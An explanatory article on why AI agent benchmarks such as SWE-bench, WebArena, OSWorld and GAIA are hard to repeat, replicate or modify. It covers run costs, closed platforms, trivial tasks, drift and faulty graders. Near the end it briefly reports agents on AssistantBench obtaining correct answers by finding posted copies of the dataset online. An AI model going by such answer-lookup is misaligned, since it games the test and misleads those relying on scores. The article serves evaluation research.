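# Why agent benchmarks are hard to reproduce or modify, and what designers do about it

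## What an agent benchmark is made of, and what it means to reproduce one

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system acts over many steps in an environment, such as a website, a desktop or a command line, and is graded on the outcome. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models and to test whether a new design helps. Well-known examples are SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software projects; WebArena, where it works on copies of popular websites; OSWorld, where it operates a desktop computer; and GAIA, where it answers questions using the web. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), who propose a common benchmark interface in *CUBE*, put the number of agent benchmarks at over 300 and say many remain largely unknown because they are too difficult to set up.

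Four barriers tend to stop other groups from checking a published score or adapting the benchmark behind it. A run may cost too much. Outsiders may be unable to obtain or change the environment. The tasks may be so easy that different systems get similar scores, and scores may change because something outside the agent has changed. How much each barrier matters depends on which part of the benchmark it affects and what the other group is trying to do.

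### One task, from starting state to grade

Take an invented task: "Export the sheet named March from budget.xlsx as a CSV file, and save it as march.csv in the Documents folder." (A CSV file holds a table as plain text, with a separator between cells.)

The *environment* is what the agent acts on. Here it is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, with a particular version of Linux, a particular spreadsheet program, the budget file and an empty Documents folder. The environment includes the starting state as well as the programs. The *harness*, the software that runs the test, starts the machine from a saved copy, gives the agent the instruction and limits it to, say, 30 steps.

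The agent then starts. It consists of a *model* and a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of earlier steps, and turns the model's reply into a click or a keystroke. The model opens the File menu, picks "Save As", chooses the CSV format and confirms a warning about lost formatting. When the model declares the task finished, or the steps run out, the harness calls the *grader*, here a short script that opens march.csv, compares every cell with a stored answer and returns 1 or 0. Each attempt is called a *rollout*, and an agent's pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves with one attempt at each.

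The script ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives a similar example in which an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. (The guide calls a rollout a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness"; the field's vocabulary is far from settled.) Graders of this kind are common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, sorted 64 benchmarks, some of them for robots, and found only 15 with a measure that tied a result to a specific capability. With the rest, a second group that gets a different score can learn little from the grades about where the two runs diverged.

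Real desktop tasks closely resemble the invented one. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, each task includes its datasets, file-system state, applications, libraries, setup procedure and deterministic measures of success. To move a task to another operating system, an evaluator prepares the matching software there and reuses the graders.

The same model can go from passing a task to failing it when something else changes. A newer spreadsheet program might separate cells with semicolons, causing the script to reject a correct file. A machine with less memory might crash when the budget file opens. A limit of ten steps might cut the agent off at the warning. Such effects can be very large. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the analyses in published papers. According to Anthropic, the grader had rejected "96.12"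 where it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be repeated exactly. The same model scored 95% after repairs to these faults and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. Both changes came together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

Benchmarks also differ in how many of the parts they supply. Lacoste and colleagues compared four. SWE-bench provides a container (a light, isolated package of software) for each task, and OSWorld provides a virtual machine with snapshots. WebArena provides a small private internet that all tasks share, though evaluators usually replace its basic browser tools with their own. Evaluators self-host these three, running fixed copies on their own machines. GAIA relies on the live internet and leaves each evaluator to build the search tool and the document reader. Two groups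 that run GAIA may therefore share little beyond the questions and the answer key.

A question-and-answer benchmark has almost none of this machinery. In GSM8K, for example, the evaluator sends the model a school mathematics problem, receives a text and compares the final number with a key. No files have to exist beforehand, and the model's answer doesn't affect what it sees next. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as treating the model as a static mapping from input to output, whereas an agent's actions change the environment and so change its later observations. Using published logs, *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) attributes about 34% of evaluation time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-bench, a customer-service test with a simulated user, to interaction with the environment. On the mathematics competition AIME, nearly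 all the time went to the model. Question-and-answer scores still don't repeat perfectly, because they depend on the prompt's wording and the sampling settings, but there is no environment to affect them.

### Repeating, replicating, modifying

"Reproducing a benchmark" can mean three different things.

The narrowest aim is to *repeat* a published score by running the same code on the same tasks with the same model. Exact agreement is an unrealistic requirement because language models' outputs vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark on the behavior of electrical grids, sensibly calls for a deterministic task and grader, so that a fixed series of actions always earns the same grade. It counts an agent's result as reproducible when independent runs give statistically stable scores, even if the transcripts differ.

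A second aim is to *replicate* a conclusion with an independent setup. Suppose a paper reports that agents working from screenshots export spreadsheets less reliably than agents working from text. Another group could write its own tasks, build its own scaffolds and use a different spreadsheet program. It would expect the agents working from text to be more reliable again, though the percentages would probably differ.

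The third is to *modify* the benchmark to test something new. An evaluator might give the instruction in Finnish, or make a pop-up window appear halfway through the task. Besides having a working copy, the evaluator has to be able to change the environment, and then has to make sure that the task is still solvable and the grader still correct.

The established terms fit these aims only loosely. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the computing society whose badges many conferences use, defines reproducibility as an independent group obtaining the same result with the original authors' materials, and replicability as obtaining it with materials the group developed itself. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records that ACM swapped the two definitions in 2020, so older papers may use the words the other way round. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) instead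 calls a result reproducible if the same data and tools yield it again, replicable if new data do, and robust if a new analysis of the same data does. There is no standard term for modification, though ACM's badge for "Functional or Reusable" materials is related.

Even repeating a run unchanged requires many details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. After an afternoon with both reports and the code, they could not decide which to cite. One score came from the official agent loop and the other from a custom one, and the maintainers had since relabeled the official version. Repeating such a run requires the versions of the tasks and grader, the scaffold, its prompt and tools,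 the stopping rule, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. It also requires the date, because providers silently point old model names at new models. A digest, which is a code computed from the contents of a container image, identifies the environment more safely than the image's name, which can later refer to different contents.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this they disclosed. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four that introduced older static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave a digest or the cost of running the models. The averages are rough because one auditor scored a small sample in a single pass. They also measure only what the papers disclosed, not whether the experiments were sound.

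### The argument of 2024

The argument that agent research had a general problem with repetition dates from July 2024, when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that poor standardization had made agent results irreproducible. They adopted the US National Academies' definition of reproducibility, which matches repetition as described above and requires that the code and data accompanying a paper be enough to reproduce the results it reports.

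Kapoor and colleagues drew their main evidence from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, on which they ran several published agents five times each. LATS, an agent that explores alternative solutions, had a published accuracy of 94.4% with GPT-4. The reruns averaged 88.0%, and the best reached 91.5%. The LATS developers had dropped four problems and had checked some solutions against only part of the tests, an error that accounted for about three points. The LDB paper, which describes an agent that debugs its own code, reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, but the reruns gave 89.6%. Of the seven published scores checked this way, four were above the best of five reruns and one, the GPT-4 baseline, was below the worst.

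The low baseline of 75% did more damage than the inflated scores because it affected a conclusion, making elaborate agents look like a great advance. When the team let GPT-4 try again after a failed test, with a little more randomness each time, it reached 93.2%, while the best elaborate agent reached 93.3%.

The team examined STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena. Its developers had left out eight of the benchmark's 812 tasks, and their logs recorded a post to a copy of Reddit as a success although the site had refused it because of a limit on posting. Because of that limit, the order of the tasks can also affect the score.

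Kapoor and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on benchmark designers. HumanEval was made for testing models, and three of its problems lack the example tests that a self-correcting agent needs. Two teams therefore deleted those problems, a third wrote new tests, and leaderboards listed all the results side by side. The other causes they named were evaluation scripts that suit only some agents, costs that rule out repeated runs, hidden dependence on the environment, and ordinary bugs. Their evidence covers only five papers and two benchmarks, and HumanEval is hardly a full agent benchmark, since the agent has no environment to explore. But the HumanEval discrepancies are hard to attribute to newer models, because Kapoor and colleagues found much the same when they repeated their analysis with model versions from June 2023.

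Since then, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) has provided a standard harness and public logs, and other developers have released shared platforms such as Harbor, NeMo Gym and OpenEnv. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist lists faults for designers to look for in tasks and graders. Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent evaluations because scaffolds and isolated test environments raise separate questions.

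### The four barriers

Better record-keeping would remove many of the faults that the 2024 paper found. The four barriers can remain even when everyone documents everything.

| Barrier | Definition | Parts it affects | Aims it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource demands | A run needs more money, hardware or labor than most groups have | Model, environment, harness | All three, and repetition most directly |
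| Closed environments | Outsiders cannot obtain, inspect or change what the agent acts on | Environment, sometimes tasks and grader | Modification above all; repetition too where access is missing |
| Trivial tasks | Leading systems solve nearly everything, or an agent can pass without ability | Tasks, grader | Replication of a conclusion; repetition stays easy |
| Fluctuation | Scores move because websites, services or the evaluator's machines change | Environment, harness | Repetition, and any comparison between runs made at different times |

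A group that has the resources for only one run cannot tell whether its score differs from the published one because of a real disagreement or chance. An environment may be closed because a company owns the software, or because the best tasks come from records of how customers use a product. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, points out that firms keep such records for their private tests. If a company lets outsiders run such a test but not open it, they can only repeat a score.

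The computer is part of what an agent acts on, so moving a benchmark to a different one can change the result, as the spreadsheet that crashed for lack of memory illustrates. Machine-learning researchers could once safely ignore this kind of fluctuation, and the definitions in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* treat a move to a different computer as too small a change to matter. Websites and online services add drift, a change over time in the environment or in the correct answer.

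Trivial tasks belong on this list because they can't show which agent is better, even though their scores repeat extremely well. If an agent solves each of *n* independent tasks with probability *p*, the standard error of its score, the typical distance from its long-run average, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 tasks, that is five percentage points at *p* = 0.5, one point at *p* = 0.99, and zero at *p* = 1. If every system passes every task, the score will be the same each time, but repeating the benchmark will not reveal which system is better. Anthropic notes that developers can still use a test at 100% to detect when a change has broken something, but that it gives no signal for improvement.

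Saturation is when leading systems solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks. A faulty task, whether easy or hard, can also produce results that agree but reveal little about the agents' ability. Suppose the designer of the spreadsheet task had mistakenly left a finished march.csv in the Documents folder. A trivial agent, one that does nothing, would then pass every time, and every group that repeated the test would get the same perfect score.

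## Resource demands: what a run costs and who can repeat it

The tasks of SWE-bench and GAIA cost nothing to download. Running an agent on them does cost money, and the bill has several parts that grow in different ways. For *N* tasks with *R* attempts at each, evaluating one agent costs roughly

*C* = *N* × *R* × (*m* + *e*) + *G* + *S*

Here *m* is the price of the model's tokens in one rollout (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers charge), and *e* is the price of running the environment for the length of the rollout. *G* is the cost of grading, and *S* is the engineering time it takes to get the benchmark working. A group spends *S* once per benchmark, but incurs *m*, *e* and *G* again for every new agent.

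The token bill rises faster than the number of steps, because a scaffold usually sends the model the whole history again at each step. Suppose each step of the spreadsheet task adds 2,000 tokens of screenshots and text. Over 30 steps, the input adds up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens, though only 60,000 of them are new. Sixty steps would take almost four times as many tokens. Providers charge less for text they have kept from an earlier request. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents on security vulnerabilities, lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens for the model GPT-5.6-Luna, and a tenth of that for cached tokens. At those prices, the input for 30 steps costs about 19 cents without caching and 3 cents with it, so an estimate that ignores caching can be several times too high.

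For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and Stroebl ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, one pass over 500 tasks costs about $920, and eight passes cost about $7,400. They estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. If that week costs $3,000, the first pass including setup costs nearly $4,000, most of it for labor.

An average of $1.84 is a poor guide to any particular run, however. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compiled the API fees (what providers charge for use of their models) for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks:

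| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reruns published analyses | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out errands on live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
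| TAU-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

For the software repairs alone, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. Running 500 such tasks could cost anywhere from $40 to $16,000, with a median of $1,630. Much of the range comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The upper end is probably inflated because Kapoor and Stroebl counted cached tokens at full price for one of their software scaffolds.

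### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard works

Kapoor and Stroebl wanted to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks, which earlier results rarely allowed. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose already had results for four or more of their models on the same scaffold. They ran nine models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, with one or two scaffolds per benchmark.

To work with the harness, a scaffold needs only one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness copies the task's files into an isolated environment (a container or a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud) and runs the agent there. It logs every model call and its cost, grades the answer and shuts the machine down. The team cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and the common interface reduced benchmark setup time from weeks to hours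 too.

Running tasks in parallel shortens the wait but uses the same number of tokens, so the budget still limited much of what the team could do. The team ran most combinations only once. It used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which raises the standard error of a score near 50% from 2.2 percentage points to 7.1. It never tested Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the evaluations to cost about $20,000. It also spent about $1,000 on TAU-bench runs that it had to discard after finding that the official scaffold contained examples from the test.

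### What drives the price up

The same model can cost very different amounts on the same tasks. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $246 with a scaffold called SeeAct and $1,577 with one called Browser-Use, for scores of 37% and 40%. With GPT-5 the more expensive scaffold did worse, scoring 32% for $736 while SeeAct scored 42% for $171. (Kapoor and Stroebl themselves cite a ninefold difference on this benchmark, but their comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold.)

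A quoted price for a benchmark means little without the name of the scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published costs, cites Exgentic, a $22,000 project in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes similar results from a study called HarnessTax, in which one model succeeded about equally often under different scaffolds at substantially different cost.

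The same caution applies to the $2,829 GAIA run. Hugging Face cites it as an example of what a frontier model can cost to run, but it was the most expensive of 32 runs and cost twenty times the median. It also seems to have scored poorly for the price. The survey lists a GAIA run at $2,828, presumably the same one, in which OpenAI's o3 scored 28.5% with a general-purpose scaffold. Another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686.

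PaperBench is expensive because it asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to Hugging Face's survey, an agent based on OpenAI's o1 used about $400 in tokens per paper, or $8,000 for the set, and occupied a GPU (the type of processor that trains and runs large models) for up to 12 hours per paper. A smaller model then graded the work against thousands of criteria for another $1,320. The survey puts the total at about $9,500. Grading with o1 would have cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI also offers a variant that costs about $4,200, but it never runs the agent's code, so it cannot show whether the replication works.

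More recent prices also vary. *SecProbe* budgets about $5,000 to test nine models with two scaffolds on 353 tasks, or 79 cents a rollout. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on the software that trains and serves large models, and the average API cost per task ranged from $1.89 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $17.98 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that one full run of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $9,940, twice as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. That index mixes agent tasks with ordinary questions. Its totals also depend on the accounting, since Artificial Analysis (2026) added the effect of cached tokens to its reported costs only in June.

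Costs of this size exclude many of the people who might check a result. According to Hugging Face, academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now reach budget limits before technical ones. Repeating runs adds to the cost, and running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Even a group with enough money may need permission to spend it. Kapoor and Stroebl found that Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month at its highest tier, and that larger evaluations required special approval. Their project used philanthropic grants and free credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing.

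### The machines

Published costs often leave out *e*, the price of the environment. The environment's first effect is to lengthen the run. *AgentCE-Bench* attributes 34% of running time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-bench to the environment, so even an instantaneous environment would make a run only about 1.5 times as fast on WebArena (1/(1 − 0.34)) and 1.7 times as fast on τ²-bench (1/(1 − 0.41)). Each share comes from a single agent's logs and would be higher with a faster model. The simulated customer in τ²-bench is itself a language model, so running that environment uses tokens as well as time.

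Some benchmarks are also awkward to install or to run at scale. Lacoste and colleagues compared the obstacles in four of them:

| Benchmark | Effort to integrate | What limits running many tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | High: evaluators must configure the network and build a way for the agent to perceive pages | Heavy virtual machines and slow resets |
| SWE-bench | Moderate: standard containers and a command line | Disk traffic from building or downloading an image for each task |
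| OSWorld | Moderate: the machine comes ready-made, but the agent must turn what it sees into exact clicks | More than 20 GB of memory per agent, and disk traffic from resets |
| GAIA | High: evaluators must build the search tool, document reader and other tools | Search quotas, rate limits and token costs |

WebArena is demanding to run because its tasks share websites, and whatever an agent posts or deletes remains until someone resets them. WebArena therefore recommends running the tasks one after another. At five minutes a task, a single pass over all 812 would take almost three days. Finishing sooner requires running several copies of the whole set of sites. These copies can conflict if they run on the same machine, because each site receives traffic at a numbered address, called a port, and copies of the same site use the same port by default. Research clusters often block the default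 ports, so each installation needs its own changes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUA-Lite* that OSWorld's virtual machine relies on KVM, a Linux feature that lets a guest system run directly on the host's processor, and that shared and cloud machines often don't offer it. The instance they measured used 31 GB of disk and 3.8 GB of its 4 GB memory allocation. Lacoste and colleagues give a much higher memory figure, 20 GB, so the requirement evidently depends heavily on the setup. Allocating as little memory as possible is risky, because a shortage can change the scores.

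Benchmarks in which agents train or serve models need GPUs, which can cost more than the tokens. In *InfraDev*, each run gets its own machine with eight GPUs. GPT-6 Sol averaged 43.9 minutes and $5.37 in API fees per task, or about 211 GPU-hours and $193 for all 36 tasks. At $2.50 an hour, Hugging Face's rate for a broadly similar chip, the GPUs would cost about $530 before grading. MLE-bench, which gives agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions, needs 1,800 GPU-hours to attempt them all once. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the GPU-hours, and a slower one may add to them. On *InfraDev*, GLM 5.3 took three times as long per task as GPT-6 Sol.

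Repository benchmarks usually build a separate image for every task, even when the tasks need mostly the same packages. Deng and colleagues instead let tasks share packages, model weights and datasets. On two of their three software projects, this cut storage by 52–57% but the time to build the environments by only 13–14%.

### Running fewer tasks

The most direct way to make a run cheaper is to use fewer tasks, which lowers *N*. Choosing them at random makes scores less precise, as the standard errors for SWE-bench Verified show, so several groups have looked for more informative tasks. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from educational testing theory. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the information one attempt gives about its ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve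 and 0.09 for one that nine in ten solve.

The filter removed 44–70% of tasks, which makes a run roughly two to three times cheaper if the remaining tasks cost about as much as the rest. Ndzomga tested this kind of reduction on existing results from eight benchmarks, predicting the results of agents that weren't used to select the tasks. The predicted rankings were close to the real ones, with a rank correlation (1 means complete agreement) between 0.90 and 0.96 for the best selection methods. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate. They explained 90% of the variation under the easiest test, but only 65% when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

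So a reduced benchmark is more reliable for ranking two agents than for measuring how good either of them is. In the hardest test, it still reversed the order of about one pair in ten. Those were probably close pairs, and the lead claimed in a new paper is often just as narrow. The filter also discards tasks that almost no agent solves, so an agent that makes a breakthrough on them gets no credit. SciCode had only four tasks in the right range, too few for the method to work. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, at intervals to check for drift, and after major jumps in ability.

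It is less clear how much the choice of tasks matters. Ndzomga found that random subsets varied a great deal from draw to draw. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), on choosing an agent within a budget, cites work in which simple random sampling did well, particularly for systems not seen before. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task subset that needs 17% of the runs and orders about 97% of pairs correctly, but any subset of that size did nearly as well if it drew evenly from all eight abilities tested. Carefully selected tasks may also fit the agents used to select them too closely. *cua-speedrun* (2026) swaps tasks in and out to preserve both the scores and the order of computer-use agents, and it checks its selections on an agent it has left out to guard against this problem. Groups that want to compare scores have to use the same subset,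 however it was chosen.

These savings are small compared with those for question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in the computing needed to run HELM, a large collection of such tests, with nearly the same ranking of models. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove, and each remaining one still requires a long rollout.

### Lighter environments

*AgentCE-Bench* removes almost the whole environment. Its agent fills gaps in a grid, such as a week's course timetable. Each entry must meet its own limits, and the whole grid must meet others, such as a maximum total price. The agent's tools read from static files, so there is no server to start and nothing to reset. Designers can lengthen a task by adding gaps, or make it harder by adding decoys that fit their own slot but break a rule for the whole grid. The environment takes almost no time to run, but running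 the models through the 324 tasks once still took between 2 and 28 hours on eight GPUs.

The drawback is that the benchmark covers less. Its six subjects, from meal planning to computer assembly, all pose the same kind of puzzle. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored between 68.5% and 79.6% on each. The designers count this consistency as a strength, but it also suggests that the six subjects add little variety. The benchmark also has no pages that fail to load or programs that behave unexpectedly, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model would do well on WebArena.

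*CUA-Lite* keeps OSWorld's original tasks but replaces its virtual machine with a container, which shares the host's operating system and doesn't need KVM. Zhou and colleagues worked out which programs and settings the virtual machine contains, then rebuilt the desktop in the container. Disk use fell from 31 GB to 6.8 GB and memory from 3.8 GB to 0.6 GB. Startup time fell less, from 29 seconds to 21.

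They then ran 13 models on both versions. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average and 5.0 at most, and the rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the copy works for choosing between models of clearly different ability, but weaker evidence that scores from the two versions can be mixed. On the original OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 points, which is less than the average difference between versions. The comparison also left out 37 of the 369 tasks, 29 because they are impossible by design and 8 because they need a Google account. The token bill, often the largest expense, is the same for both versions.

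### Predicting scores from cheaper tests

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predict agent benchmark scores from short tests, without any rollouts. They took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks and collected the same models' results on 19 sets of short tests. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 short items, favoring those on which the models' results followed their order on the agent benchmark and giving some preference to those that best captured general differences between models. They then used regression to weight the items, so a new model's predicted score is a weighted sum of its results on the 100 items. At their prices, a pass over SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $595, and the short items cost less than 1% of that.

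Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its score from the other 13. The average error was 3.8 points, and the method ordered about 84% of pairs of models correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the method ordered more than a fifth of the pairs incorrectly. This can happen if the models' scores are close together, since a small error can then reverse their order.

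One reason for caution is that SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 items selected to predict its scores involve images. Song and colleagues explain that visual puzzles happened to separate the leading models, while most models could already do the simple coding items. The prediction therefore rests on a pattern among 14 models, which a developer could break by improving a model's coding without improving its vision. They accept that errors may grow for unfamiliar kinds of model and advise refreshing the calibration set, which means someone must keep paying for full runs. All their agent scores came from one harness, so the method can't compare scaffolds. It can help decide which models deserve a full run, but it can't confirm a published score.

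### Common interfaces and published logs

The engineering cost *S* multiplies when every platform connects to benchmarks in its own way. Four platforms and five benchmarks then need 20 connectors, but only nine if both sides follow one standard. Lacoste and colleagues proposed *CUBE* as such a standard in March 2026. It defines how an agent observes and acts in a task, how a harness lists and starts tasks, how evaluators install the benchmark, and how a public registry describes it. A benchmark's designer declares what it needs, such as a virtual machine, and the evaluator chooses whether a laptop, a cloud provider or a research cluster will supply it. Every package must also include a few test tasks and a scripted agent, so that evaluators can check an installation before they spend money on a model.

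A standard like this saves labor only if many people adopt it, and it doesn't save tokens or memory. *CUBE* has competitors, including a similar proposal from the AgentBeats project. *CUBE* requires designers to supply default tools with each benchmark. Evaluators can replace them, but if they keep the defaults, their scores may differ from older ones obtained with other tools. Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard give some idea of the risk of using one set of tools everywhere. Its general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than the specialized ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

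Groups can avoid paying for a run by reusing results that others have published. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, universities and auditors keep paying for overlapping evaluations because most reports give only a final score. Its survey promotes Every Eval Ever, the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for detailed results. The survey claims, without giving a calculation, that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. Published logs have already proved useful in Ndzomga's study of task subsets, which relied on results from existing leaderboards, including 242 runs that had cost about $46,000. If the logs include an agent's full answers, a group can also fix a faulty grader and regrade those answers without rerunning the agent.

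Logs let outsiders check how an agent got its score, but not whether a second run would give the same score or how a newer model would perform. Publishing logs can also expose the benchmark's answers. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and Stroebl identified eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer online, in a posted copy of the dataset or in a paper.

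## Closed environments: what outsiders cannot obtain, inspect or change

Even a group with enough money and machines may be unable to obtain, inspect or change part of a benchmark. Five parts are commonly closed, and several can be closed in the same benchmark.

| Closed part | Example | What outsiders cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | WorkArena runs on ServiceNow's business software | Keep an old version, restore an exact starting state or change how the software works |
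| Outside services and accounts | Research agents use commercial search engines; eight OSWorld tasks need Google Drive | Give every agent the same conditions |
| Tasks and answers | GAIA and AssistantBench have private test sets | Look for faulty tasks, adapt them or score an agent themselves |
| Scaffold or grader | A developer publishes a score without the agent's code | Separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, or find grading errors |
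| Model | A provider changes the model behind an unchanged name | Run the same model again |

### A test on a vendor's platform

*WorkArena* (2024) tests agents on routine office work in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for things like support tickets and equipment orders. It has 33 kinds of task, such as filtering a list or filling in a form, with 19,912 variants in total. Each task's setup code, scripted solution and checking function are public, but the platform is proprietary, and evaluators use copies, called instances, that ServiceNow hosts.

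According to ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*, an evaluator gets access by applying through the Hugging Face website, waiting for approval and then logging in from the machine that will run the test. Applicants give their name, organization, professional email address and a short description of their research, and promise to use the instances only for evaluation. ServiceNow monitors use and revokes access if someone breaks the rules. It may also wipe or withdraw an instance at any time without notice, and it offers no help with customization.

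These conditions hardly hinder someone who wants to repeat a score this month, but they are more of a problem for someone who wants to repeat it in two years or adapt the test. The ban on training also rules out using the scripted solutions to produce training examples. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), an extension with 682 longer tasks, promoted them as a source of thousands of such examples. Its agents worked on free Personal Developer Instances, which anyone can still request from ServiceNow. The AI Alliance's *WorkArena*, a version for the CUBE interface, also relies on these instances. Using them avoids the application form, but the platform is just as closed.

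Several of the extension's designers worked at ServiceNow, but even they describe the lack of access to proprietary code as a challenge. They wanted each task to be equally hard regardless of what else was running. Since they could not rebuild the platform, they wrote an installer that applies the same settings, page layouts and reference articles to every instance. Each task runs in a new user account, which the software deletes afterwards. They also created ten fictional company brands, each with its own colors and logo. The platform already lets customers make all of these changes.

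*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates several benchmarks for computer-use agents. It rates WorkArena as realistic because its platform is real and unmodified, but fails it on isolation because evaluators cannot snapshot an instance or reset it to exactly the same state. If a score changes between two runs, evaluators therefore cannot rule out a change in the platform as the cause.

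### Accounts, search engines and private tasks

Sometimes only a few tasks depend on an outside company. In *OSWorld*, a benchmark maintained by the group XLANG, eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive. Setting them up can fail because the evaluator's network address has changed, Google has limited requests or the service is unavailable in the region. XLANG lets evaluators either configure these tasks by hand or leave them out, and asks them to state which they did.

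Leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks is a sensible compromise, but it makes close scores harder to compare. An agent that solves 253 of the other 361 tasks scores 70.1%. With the Google Drive tasks included, it would score between 68.6% and 70.7%, depending on how many of the eight it solved. That range is wider than GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents that do research on the web may depend on a commercial search engine for nearly every task. The provider decides which pages to index and how to rank them, and can change either without telling anyone. Two groups that test the same model with different search engines, or with the same one a few months apart, may give it quite different evidence.

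The official leaderboards of GAIA and AssistantBench use private test sets. Kapoor and Stroebl had to use the public sets for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and they warn that the private tasks may be distributed differently. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private set for faults like those Anthropic found in CORE-Bench.

### Missing scaffolds, unseen graders and changing models

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a score can depend on an unreleased scaffold. It tested agents on 72 programming tasks in Godot, a free program for making games. The model Qwen-3.8-Max solved 44.4% of the tasks with the scaffold Claude Code, 29.2% with OpenCode and 26.4% with Codex. These figures come from one attempt per task, but three runs with Claude Code had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap between Claude Code and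 Codex.

Che and colleagues' tests of their own grader also show why outsiders should be able to inspect one. For 36 of the tasks, they prepared 666 faulty solutions, each lacking one required ability. An early version of the grader accepted 127 of them, which revealed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. Repairing the grader had little effect on real results, changing only three outcomes from a pass to a fail among the submissions of nine models. But finding this out required access to the grader, which outsiders don't have when it is closed.

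Even when everything else is public, the model may change. Programs reach a hosted model through an *endpoint*, an address that identifies the model by name. Kapoor and Stroebl found that the cloud provider Together AI had switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer model, R1 0528, on the day the newer model was released, without changing the endpoint's name. Evaluations run before and after the switch therefore tested different models under the same name.

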